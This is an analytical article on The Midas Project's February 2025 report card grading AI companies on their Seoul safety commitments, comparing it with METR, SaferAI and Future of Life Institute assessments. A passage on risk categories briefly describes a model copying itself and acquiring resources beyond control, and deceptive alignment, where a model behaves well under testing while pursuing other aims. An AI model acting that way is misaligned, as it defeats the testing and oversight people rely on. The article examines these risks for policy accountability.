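# Jimmy Pham and The Midas Project's tracking of AI companies' Seoul safety commitments

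## The 2024 Seoul commitments and the founding of The Midas Project

Jimmy Pham was Program Manager at The Midas Project, a small American nonprofit that monitors AI companies, when the group published its Seoul Commitment Tracker in February 2025. The tracker is an online report card that grades sixteen AI companies on a promise they made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish policies on how they test their most capable models for severe risks and what they do if they find any. No company got better than a B-, and Pham commented on the result in the group's press release.

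Pham's known public record consists of that two-sentence comment. The Midas Project (2025) published it on 19 February 2025, alongside a quotation from Tyler Johnston, the group's founder and Executive Director. Nearly everything else on record about the group's early aims and methods comes from Johnston, and nothing shows how far Pham shares Johnston's views. A search for the name mostly turns up someone else, the founder of KOTO International, who came from the travel business and has a World Economic Forum profile titled *Jimmy Pham*. No public source links the two.

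### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, lists sixteen signatories. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu.ai from China. On 7 February 2025 the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported four additions, which brought the total to twenty: the chipmaker Nvidia, the coding start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai.

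The text has a preamble and eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three "outcomes". It covers only "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company whose models trail well behind the leaders could therefore argue that the detailed duties don't apply to it yet, although it still agreed to publish a policy.

Outcome 1 covers risk management and contains most of the substantive commitments. Signatories promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also promise to set risk thresholds, often called red lines, at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company must describe the safeguards that will keep risks below its thresholds and the steps it will take if a model reaches one. If no safeguard can keep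 a risk below the threshold, signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Suppose a company sets its red line at a model that could talk an untrained person through making a biological weapon. It would test how close each new model came to that line. If a model came too close, the company might train it to refuse such requests, or tighten security so that nobody could steal the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and strip out the refusals. The company would then assess the remaining risk, and if that still crossed the line, it would have to stop.

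The effect of the commitments depends on the risk thresholds, which each company sets itself. The text constrains the companies a little. They should take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, explain how they chose the thresholds, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. They can define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as they can tell whether a model has crossed it. But the text sets no minimum standard for thresholds, so a company could pick one that no model would reach for years.

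The company text also does not list the severe risks it refers to. Governments went slightly further at the same summit. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, 27 nations and the EU set a goal of developing shared risk thresholds. Their examples of severe risks included a model that helps malicious actors acquire chemical or biological weapons, and a model that can evade human oversight.

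Outcome 2 covers internal accountability. Signatories commit to assigning roles, responsibilities and enough resources to keep the promises in Outcome 1. Outcome 3 covers public transparency. Companies commit to publishing how they are carrying out the commitments, but they may withhold information that would increase risk, or sensitive commercial information if the harm of disclosing it outweighs the benefit to society. They also commit to explaining "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their models and policies, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

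In the preamble, signatories also affirm existing good practices, such as red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses), rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

To show that they had done all this, the companies agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy document on severe risks, by the next summit in the series. The text identifies it only as "the upcoming AI Summit in France", which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The Midas Project took that date as the deadline, so the four late signatories joined three days before their frameworks were due.

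The text sets no penalty for a company that misses the deadline or breaks its commitments, and it assigns no outside body to check compliance. For its article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments. The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and called them "a historic first". There was already some reason to doubt that companies would keep voluntary commitments. As Computer Weekly noted, four major developers had agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park, to open their systems to testing before release, and Politico had reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

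The preamble also allows the companies' approaches to "evolve in the future" because the science is still developing, provided they give their reasons in public updates. On a narrow reading, this lets a company replace one testing method with a better one. But the clause covers the approaches in all eight paragraphs, including the promise to stop, so on a broad reading a company could loosen a red line or drop that promise and stay within the text by publishing an explanation. By July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, held that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

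Outsiders could still check a fair amount without anyone's permission. They could see whether a company had published a safety framework by the Paris summit, and whether the document included thresholds, safeguards and a procedure for stopping. It is much harder for them to tell whether a company follows its framework in private. No government had publicly graded companies even on the easier checks, which left an opening for a group with very little money.

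### A watchdog modelled on cage-free campaigns

On its website, The Midas Project dates its founding to early 2024 and describes most of its campaign participants as unpaid volunteers. The name refers to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found he couldn't eat. The group credits experts such as Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell with the parallel concern about AI, that a powerful system with a badly specified goal will deliver exactly what its makers asked for, even if it isn't what they wanted.

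Johnston came from animal advocacy. He had worked at the Good Food Institute and at The Humane League, which runs public campaigns to get food companies to improve the treatment of farmed animals. In its best-known successes, campaigners picked a company that bought eggs from caged hens, told its customers, and kept campaigning until the company promised to stop. Nearly all the big American food companies eventually made that promise. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 podcast *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)* presents The Midas Project's work as the same watchdog tactics applied to AI.

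Johnston (2024) explained why he thought they would carry over in *Announcing The Midas Project*, a 13 June post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with limited resources. He saw AI risk as partly a market failure. He argued that companies are in a race that pushes even the cautious ones to cut corners, and that people tell pollsters they are worried but don't let that worry affect which products they buy. He considered regulation, the usual remedy, the most promising one, but thought it was coming too slowly and that nobody yet knew which rules would work best. In the meantime, a campaign could single out the least responsible companies and demand that they match what their competitors already did. If being last became embarrassing enough, companies would compete to avoid it.

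This put Johnston between activists who dismissed company safety policies as public relations and those who wanted a worldwide moratorium on AI development. He sympathized with the second group and was a volunteer and board member at PauseAI, but he thought there was also room for smaller demands that a company could meet.

Commenters on the forum pressed Johnston on the analogy with eggs. One argued that animal campaigns had worked only on companies that sell to the public, whereas a coding tool is sold mainly to other businesses. Johnston replied with figures from Chicken Watch, which tracks animal welfare pledges. It listed 586 commitments from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors, and some of these companies have almost no retail customers. The commenter conceded the point but also raised a stronger objection, that AI companies probably fear losing staff and attracting regulation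 more than bad publicity, so a campaign might do better to target employees, policymakers and investors. Johnston agreed with much of this.

Johnston himself noted a further weakness in a footnote, which was that it was still unclear how far the food companies would keep their cage-free promises. A campaign wins when a company makes a pledge, but the hens benefit only if the company follows through. Similarly, the sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments had yet to deliver on them.

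The theory also depends on the leaders setting a standard worth catching up with. By February 2025, when the safety frameworks were due, Johnston was not sure they had. He wrote that he saw little urgency or rigour in the policies, and that they differed mostly in how vague they were.

### The campaign against Cognition

The group launched its first major campaign with the June 2024 post. It targeted Cognition, a start-up less than a year old and valued at $2 billion, rather than any of the Seoul signatories. Cognition's product, Devin, is a coding agent that can browse the web and write and run code with little supervision. Johnston complained that Cognition had told the public virtually nothing about whether it tested for misuse or unintended behaviour. The group had emailed to ask and got no reply. It called on the company to publish a safety policy based on risk evaluations, as leading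 developers had done. Supporters could sign a petition, share the campaign on social media, or take on small tasks through an online "action hub".

One commenter thought Cognition was the wrong target. As far as the commenter knew, it did not train large models from scratch but built on other companies' models, using perhaps less than one per cent of the computing power that had gone into them. The commenter thought the gravest risks lay with the companies doing the training. Johnston basically agreed about where the risk lay, but he had chosen Cognition for tactical reasons. A new group needed a campaign it could win, and Cognition made a risky product, lagged on safety and was too small to ignore a campaign. He pointed out that animal groups had started with local restaurants that served foie gras and worked up to McDonald's.

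The campaign achieved little. In a funding appeal from late 2024, The Midas Project reported that Cognition had responded by releasing an acceptable use policy, and Johnston added that he did not think the campaign had yet been strong enough. The version of Cognition's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) dated 15 January 2026 restricts what customers may do with Devin and with Windsurf, the company's other coding product. The safety policy the group had asked for would instead commit Cognition to testing its agent and acting on the results. Johnston's word is the only evidence linking the acceptable use policy to the campaign. Software companies routinely publish such terms, and Cognition might well have done so anyway.

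To his credit, Johnston told donors in the appeal that the strongest argument against giving the group money was probably the weak track record of its first campaign, together with the danger that its attacks would put AI company staff off safety altogether. He suspected that companies ignore a campaigner until it reaches a certain size and then take it seriously. That may be true, but one would also expect the founder of a small group to hope so. He did say that the group would consider closing or changing course if it saw no signs of clear impact.

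Cognition could ignore the group partly because the company had never promised anything. The Seoul signatories made written commitments to two governments, with a deadline. This makes the group's case much easier to argue, since it no longer has to persuade anyone that a safety policy is reasonable to ask for.

### The group's own transparency

A reader of the launch post also complained that they could not find out from The Midas Project's website who worked there, who funded it or what sort of legal entity it was. The reader wrote that, as far as an outsider could tell, the group might be a competitor of the company it was attacking.

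Johnston replied that he was the founder and director, and had posted under his own name for that reason. He said that the group, as a nonprofit, would disclose details of its funding and leadership in its annual filings. He added that campaigning organisations such as Greenpeace often had no staff page, and that he wanted to protect individual contributors because the work could make "some powerful enemies". He was open to adding a leadership page once the leadership had grown. The critics were not satisfied. One answered that Greenpeace is large and long established, while new organisations usually do list their people. Anyone hostile could find the names in a minute anyway, and policymakers would want to know who they were dealing with.

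The critics had the stronger argument, at least in June 2024. The group was a few months old and had no annual filing yet. An American charity's filings show its officers and total income, but the public copy can omit its donors' names. Johnston's worry about enemies was still reasonable, as OpenAI later subpoenaed the group.

Within months, The Midas Project disclosed some of the missing information. In its late-2024 appeal, it reported that it had done all its work since the summer on less than $25,000, and that its bank balance and pending grants totaled about $50,000, enough for roughly a year. Most of the money came from individuals. The largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and the group was seeking another $119,000. Some institutions had found such adversarial work hard to support for legal and reputational reasons. On its donation page,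 *The Midas Project*, the group rules out direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors and gifts from those companies' leaders. This policy addresses the suspicion about competitors fairly directly, though readers have to take it on trust.

Johnston was then the only full-time employee. He wanted to use new funding to hire a co-founder or program director first, and then a full-time campaigner. By the following February the group had a Program Manager, Pham, though no public source gives his start date or describes his duties. The group has grown since. In 2026 the journalist Leighton Woodhouse announced in *Guess Who Doesn’t Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi?* that he was working for the group, making YouTube videos.

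## The February 2025 report card and Jimmy Pham's comment on it

The tracker went online on 10 February 2025, the day the safety frameworks were due. Johnston announced it in an online comment and wrote that he had made it himself, so it is unclear how much of the work was Pham's. Johnston planned to keep updating the tracker as companies published or changed their policies. On 19 February, The Midas Project issued the press release with the main results and Pham's comment.

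### What the tracker found

Ten of the sixteen signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of their commitments. The group named three of them: Meta, Mistral AI and xAI. Six companies received an F, and Anthropic got the best grade, a B-.

The word "component" refers to the group's own marking scheme. On its home page, The Midas Project describes the tracker as covering "five key components", but neither that page nor the press release lists them. One could divide the eight paragraphs of the Seoul text into five components in several ways, so any list would be a guess. Anthropic is the only company named with a grade in either place, and the release refers readers to the tracker for the other grades.

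The tracker covered both whether a company had done what it promised and whether the resulting policy was any good. A company could keep its promise by publishing a framework with a red line, safeguards and a procedure for stopping, but set the red line absurdly high. Another company might test its models with great care and still break its promise because it published nothing.

The letter grades mostly measure quality, unlike the count of ten, which measures whether companies kept their promises. Johnston described the grades as a view of the commitments "as written", and as implemented where there was evidence. The group's figures support this. If ten companies fell short on some component, the other six fulfilled them all, but none of those six got an A, so they must have lost marks for something other than a missing component.

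METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, kept its own list of which companies had published safety frameworks. An early-2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that nine of the original sixteen signatories had published a framework and that xAI had published a draft. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published none. METR listed IBM and Samsung separately. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices, which METR did not count as a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on the user's device.

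That makes six companies without a proper framework, which matches the number of F grades. They may well be the same six, but the press release doesn't name the companies that failed. If all six are among the ten that fell short, as they surely should be, then four companies fell short despite having published something. Two of those are Meta and xAI, and the other two must be among Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. xAI had published only a draft, and Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that the company later missed its own deadline of 10 May for completing it.

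The group's main criticism of quality was that the risk thresholds at all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, were vague and "non-comprehensive". For example, a company might set its threshold at a model that "significantly" helps a novice make a biological weapon, without saying how much help is significant or whether the comparison is with a novice who has a search engine, a textbook or nothing at all. It could instead give a figure, such as the share of novices who complete a set of laboratory tasks with and without the model. Without a figure, people who work for the company that wants to release the model decide whether it has crossed the threshold. If the thresholds are not comprehensive, a model could also be dangerous in a way that none of them covers.

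Others had made the same complaint. METR's list of resources includes an article from the Federation of American Scientists that criticizes "underspecified risk thresholds". The companies have an excuse, since nobody knows exactly how much real danger a given test score indicates, and a precise number might be wrong. But this seems a better argument for a provisional number than for no number, because outsiders could at least see when the company changed it.

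The group also gave some credit. It found that many of the companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, specifically addressed risks that AI safety experts had warned about. Two of these are misuse by people, who might use a model to build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The other two concern the model's own behaviour:

- Model autonomy is the ability to carry out long tasks without supervision. At the dangerous end, a model might copy itself to other computers, or acquire money and computing power, without anyone being able to stop it.
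- Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model behaves well during training and testing because good behaviour gets it deployed, while having other aims that it would pursue given the chance.

Deceptive alignment is hard for any safety framework to address, because frameworks rely on testing and a deceptively aligned model would pass the tests. Several companies had nonetheless included it in their policies, which was an achievement by the standards of early 2025.

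The companies' different terms also make their documents harder to compare. A later comparison, *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), found that the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had similar structures but used different names. For their versions of the red line in the Seoul text, Anthropic sets "Capability Thresholds", Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels", and OpenAI rates capabilities as "High" or "Critical" within "Tracked Categories".

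### Pham's statement

Pham said the assessment showed "both progress and remaining gaps" in responsible AI development. Pham added that, as the industry matures, governments and civil society have "a critical role" in ensuring that companies don't profit from "the reputational benefits of safety promises" while failing to follow through on them.

Pham's comment is polite for a press release that announces six F's. Johnston was, if anything, more polite in the same release, calling the Seoul commitments "an extraordinary step forward" and saying it was time for each signatory to follow through. Nine days earlier, he had written online that both compliance and quality were "much worse than I would have hoped". Organisations write press releases with officials and journalists in mind, so Pham's mild tone is weak evidence of Pham's private opinion of the companies.

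The second sentence contains an argument that Pham did not spell out, so what follows is a reading of one short statement. A company gets credit for a safety promise on the day it signs. The British technology department called the Seoul agreements historic before the companies had done anything to carry them out. Keeping the promise costs money, because staff have to run tests and a bad result could delay a product. The Seoul text sets no penalty for breaking it and gives nobody the job of checking. A company that cared only about profit would therefore sign and do as little as possible. Its more careful competitors would get about the same credit while paying for the tests, which gives them less reason to keep testing. On this reading, somebody outside the industry has to impose consequences on companies that break their promises.

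There is some support for the idea that companies got credit just for having a plan. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post written when the companies signed, complained that people gave almost no attention to the content of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's existing policies, or to whether the companies followed them, and that public discussion only divided companies into those with safety plans and those without. If that was right, a thin plan helped a company's reputation as much as a thorough one. Letter grades address this fairly directly, because they show people who will never read sixteen policies that some are better than others.

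It is less clear whose good opinion benefited the companies. Johnston had argued when he launched the group that people who worry about AI don't let the worry affect which products they buy. If so, the benefit can't come mainly from customers, and more likely comes from governments deciding whether to regulate and staff deciding where to work. That would make it sensible for Pham to mention governments, since they can withhold something the companies want. But the governments that announced the pledge would also look foolish if it failed, so unlike a watchdog group, they had a reason not to publicize broken promises.

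Pham did not say what governments should do. They could pass a law, refuse contracts to companies that break their commitments, or publish their own grades, all of which are compatible with Pham's sentence. The sentence is consistent with support for mandatory rules but does not call for them.

If companies are punished for breaking promises, they may stop making them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul commitments, so it got no grade. Had it signed and then done nothing, it would presumably have got an F. A report card limited to signatories can't solve this problem alone. A law would, because it would apply whether or not a company had promised anything, and so would a campaign that criticized companies for refusing to sign.

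### Johnston's objections to the Meta and Google policies

Johnston's commentary went further than Pham's. He mentioned two reasons people gave for thinking voluntary frameworks would help. One was that companies would compete to look safest, but he saw little sign of this. The other was that companies would try out different safety practices, and lawmakers could later require the ones that worked. But lawmakers can't learn much from policies that differ mostly in how vague they are. He still hoped that companies would feel more pressure to prove themselves as AI became more powerful, and that the report card would show outsiders that some frameworks deserved more trust than others.

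He also singled out one clause from each of the policies that Meta and Google had published just before the deadline. No source shows whether Pham agreed with him about either clause.

In its security clause, Meta limited access to a small number of experts and promised protections against hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Johnston objected to the last two words. He wrote that with such a disclaimer, a company might as well promise million-dollar cheques to anyone who asks. He took it to mean that Meta would protect the model if doing so was in Meta's interest, which is how companies make decisions anyway.

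The cheque comparison is a bit unfair. On the most natural reading, the qualification applies only to the protections against hackers, not to the limit on access. Some qualification is also reasonable, since no company can promise to keep out every foreign intelligence service, however much it spends. Business contracts often contain such phrases, but the other party to a contract can go to court and argue that more was practicable. Meta's framework has no other party, so Meta alone decides what is practicable. Meta could have limited its promise more usefully by naming the attackers it expected to withstand, for instance criminal gangs but not governments.

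Google's clause is harder to dismiss. Google called the safety of frontier AI "a global public good" and pointed out that certain safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole field applies them. It therefore said that adopting its framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

Suppose Google trains a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. It spends heavily on securing the weights, and the restrictions slow its researchers. Six months later a competitor trains an equally capable model and protects it badly, so anyone who wants a dangerous model can steal that one instead. Google has spent the money and slowed its research, but the public is barely safer. The public might even be less safe if Google falls behind and a more careless company takes the lead. A promise to act if others do can be better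 than an unconditional one in this situation, because it gives the others a reason to act. Arms control treaties work this way, and few people would call a country insincere for declining to disarm alone. Google was also open about its condition, which is better than making an unconditional promise and quietly dropping it later.

Even so, the argument doesn't justify everything Google concluded from it. It is strongest for theft and misuse, where an attacker can target the company with the weakest safeguards. It is much weaker for harm caused by Google's own model, since a safeguard that stops that model from acting against its operators reduces the danger whatever anyone else does. Google's statement began with "certain mitigations", but its last clause covered the framework's protocols in general.

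The condition is also too loose to work like a treaty. Google did not say which organisations it meant, what would count as a similar protocol, or who would judge. With dozens of AI developers, one will always be doing less. A company that wanted its competitors to adopt a safeguard could name them, specify the safeguard, and promise to adopt it once they had.

At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies made the same promises at the same time, in a weak attempt to solve the problem Google described. Johnston asked sarcastically whether he had missed some language in the commitments that let companies abandon them if others did worse or if keeping them was bad for business. The text as AGORA archived it makes no exception for what competitors do, and its only allowance for commercial interests is that companies may withhold sensitive information. The closest it comes to such an exception is letting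 companies' approaches evolve, and companies must explain those changes publicly.

Johnston acknowledged that it was useful for companies to state their intentions publicly, and that this might help lawmakers turn them into rules later. But he didn't consider the clauses commitments. He compared them to the safeguards that Anthropic had said it anticipated using for a more dangerous class of models, without binding itself to them. He was content if Meta and Google meant something similar, but he wanted them to label it that way. This seems right. It is unclear whether either clause affected a grade, because the press release gives no reason why Meta fell short and doesn't mention whether Google did.

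### How much weight the grades can bear

Johnston told readers not to take the grades too seriously. He called the tracker "one opinionated take" and asked people to tell him if anything surprised them or he had missed something. The press release left out this caution and presented the B- and the six F's as findings.

The grades rested almost entirely on published text. Johnston counted implementation where he had evidence, but several frameworks were only days old, so there was nothing to observe yet. The commitments also let companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk. When a framework lacks some detail, an outside reader can't tell whether the company has a good reason for keeping it private or never worked it out.

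Some of the results are much firmer than others. Anyone can confirm that a company published no framework, and METR's list broadly matches the tracker. Calling the thresholds vague is a judgement, but readers can check it against the documents. A different grader would be most likely to disagree about gaps such as the one between a B- and a C, which depend on how the group weighed one component against another.

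Other organisations handled this differently. METR declined to grade the policies. It stated that listing a policy was not an endorsement, and its *Common Elements* (2025), published in March, set out to describe what the twelve policies then available had in common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies against established risk management practice, which readers can use to check the scores. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes its grading sheets and a company survey in its appendices. These projects are larger than a group with about a year's funding could have managed in early 2025.

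The Midas Project is also a campaigning organisation, which gives it a reason to grade harshly. The group says that when it finds companies backtracking, it presses them publicly and mobilizes their employees and customers. A company with a bad grade could fairly object that the group was looking for targets. But Johnston's strategy depended on having a leader for the others to catch up with, and the group didn't give Anthropic an A even though one would have suited that strategy.

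In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a later piece in its newsletter Model Republic, The Midas Project complained that AI companies check their own compliance and also write the standards for that check. This matters for Pham's argument about follow-through because a company is much harder to catch crossing a vague red line than a precise one. If outsiders punished only broken promises, they would reward vagueness, and the companies would soon notice. Grading the quality of the promises too, even if the grades are opinionated, reduces that reward.

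## How the companies kept their promises after the deadline

Most of the companies that had no safety framework at the deadline still haven't published one. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. On its running list, METR names six signatories that have published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two, IBM and Samsung, have the same kinds of document that METR had listed separately in early 2025.

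Among the sixteen original signatories, the only change in ten months was that xAI finished its draft. The tracker's six F's probably went to the six original signatories without a proper framework. The grades had not led any of them to publish one by December, so all six could have received an F again.

The most recent evidence covers two of these companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework as of 3 June 2026. Mistral may have written one privately, because it has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and companies that follow the code's safety rules must give a framework to the EU's AI Office. A private framework might satisfy the regulator, but it would not meet Mistral's Seoul commitment to publish one.

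Some of the published frameworks lack the thresholds or the promise to stop that the Seoul text calls for. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies included all three (Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and Cohere included none.

The tracker also implied that six companies had fulfilled every component, but METR's six include Meta, which The Midas Project named among the companies that fell short. This difference suggests that the verdict on Meta was more debatable than the one on Mistral. It doesn't show that the tracker was wrong about Meta, because METR recorded only whether an element was present, and some companies had updated their policies in the meantime.

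### xAI's draft and the versions that followed

xAI offers the fullest test of the tracker, because The Midas Project singled it out in February 2025 and the company has since published at least three more versions of its framework.

xAI's February draft ran to eight pages and covered only future models "not currently in development", according to a TechCrunch report quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*. It therefore placed no limits on the Grok models that people were already using. xAI gave itself three months to finish the document. The Midas Project noticed when 10 May passed without a final version, a check anyone could have made by reading the draft and noting the deadline. The press then reported the missed deadline.

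The February summit where xAI released the draft was in Paris, but TechCrunch and Çelebi both called it the AI Seoul Summit. The error makes the draft look like part of the original pledge, which xAI had made almost nine months earlier. The draft was all xAI had ready when the framework was due.

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that xAI had committed in Seoul to disclosing its models' capabilities and being open about its risk assessments. The company did not answer her questions. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, replied publicly that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results, and outsiders could not tell which tests it had run or whether Grok 4 had done worryingly well on them. He may well be right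 that xAI ran the tests, in which case it failed only to disclose them. Google and OpenAI had also released models before their system cards were ready, though most leading developers had published at least some safety information about their most powerful models.

xAI's final framework appeared in August, about three months late, and it was weaker than the draft in several places. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in AI risk management, compared the two versions in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. In August xAI dropped its February commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and it replaced a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" with a statement that it "may" do so.

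The SaferAI researchers, partly citing the monitoring site AI Lab Watch, also report that xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds and that Grok 4 then exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. A month later, xAI published a final version without the thresholds. It gave no clear justification, so outsiders can't rule out that it removed them because Grok 4 had exceeded them. But the draft didn't apply to existing models anyway, and xAI might have decided that the tests were poor.

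xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, came out just before California's SB 53 took effect, and xAI states in it that the framework complies with that law. It includes two numerical conditions for deploying a model:

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
- It must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

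The first is a reasonable start, although somebody who kept rephrasing a question might still get an answer. The second is a very low bar, since a model that lied 49% of the time on the test would pass. The Midas Project had complained that companies' thresholds were vague, but this one is precise enough for readers to see how little it requires.

The current version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June. xAI organized it around four risks from the EU's code of practice: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company now promises to develop or release a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. This is closer to the Seoul wording than xAI's earlier framework, in which METR found no conditions for halting development. However, the passage on what counts as acceptable refers to thresholds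 and "risk tiers" but gives no figures for them.

Both recent versions of xAI's framework follow the wording of laws much more closely than that of the Seoul commitments. Pham had said that governments and civil society each had a part in making companies follow through. A watchdog caught xAI's missed deadline, but the company seems to have written its later frameworks mainly for regulators.

### How two other groups graded the companies

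SaferAI's researchers judged the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria, based on the standards of industries that have handled serious dangers for decades, such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company has stated the maximum risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths. The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion, weighted the criteria by importance, and published their reasoning for all 780 scores. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

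The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI was second with 33%. The researchers deliberately chose an ambitious standard and expected a young industry to fall well short of it, so the scores are not comparable to exam marks.

They also calculated that a company copying the best framework on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This supports Johnston's strategy of demanding that the worst companies match what their competitors already do, since most companies could improve a great deal without inventing anything. They had the most room to improve in governance, which includes audits and who has the power to stop a release. Copying the best practices there would give a score of 75%, against a median of 20%. Doing the same for analysing risks and setting limits would give only 39%, possibly because nobody yet knows how to do this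 well for AI.

There are reasons to be careful with the 54%. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belonged to a company outside the five leading developers, and a company can easily promise elaborate precautions for models it isn't close to building. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42, which came third, write its framework. They scored what companies had written, so a company could do well by describing a good process that it never follows.

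The Future of Life Institute made a broader assessment. Its staff compiled evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas, including safety testing, existing harms, safety frameworks and whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic again came first, with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

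| Company | Seoul signatory | Score on SaferAI's 65 criteria | Institute's grade for frameworks | Institute's overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | No framework | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No framework | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | 16% | D | F |
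| DeepSeek | No | No framework | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No framework | F | F |

In both gradings, as in the tracker, Anthropic's framework ranked first but was still far from good. Anthropic got the same B- in the institute's frameworks category, the nearest equivalent to the tracker. Both gradings also support the complaint about vague thresholds. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, every company scored below 25% for defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify, and the institute's reviewers found that thresholds were rarely quantitative. The two gradings are only partly independent, though, because the institute's reviewers set the grades in its frameworks category using SaferAI's criteria and evidence.

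The tracker and SaferAI's ratings again differ most on Meta. It fell short on the tracker but narrowly beat Google DeepMind on SaferAI's criteria, largely because it described specific ways a model could lead to a catastrophe. It scored only 15% on governance, which the Seoul commitments also cover, so that may be where The Midas Project found it lacking.

The institute's overall grades and the tracker measure different things. xAI's F partly reflects reports that people used Grok to produce sexualized images of minors, which has little to do with whether xAI published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never signed the Seoul commitments, so their grades can't reflect broken promises. Z.ai signed but published nothing, and it got the same D- as Alibaba Cloud. A company that avoided signing would gain very little in this index, but the tracker would not cover it at all.

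The institute also tried to find out whether companies follow their frameworks in practice, which The Midas Project could hardly do in February 2025. The institute lists Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented their frameworks, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as still implementing theirs. But it based Anthropic's listing on the company's own survey answer, and it acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it.

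Mistral objected to its grade, telling Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their models' weights, because their business customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This is a fair point about some of the 37 indicators, but it doesn't explain the missing framework. A company can't take back released weights, so if anything it has more reason to decide beforehand which models would be too dangerous to release. Axios also noted that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Companies could therefore accuse the institute of bias, as they could The Midas Project.

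### The weakened promises to pause

Even the best-graded companies have retreated from the promise to stop. In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and removed its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers described the replacement as "consideration" of a pause, depending on what competitors do. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry.

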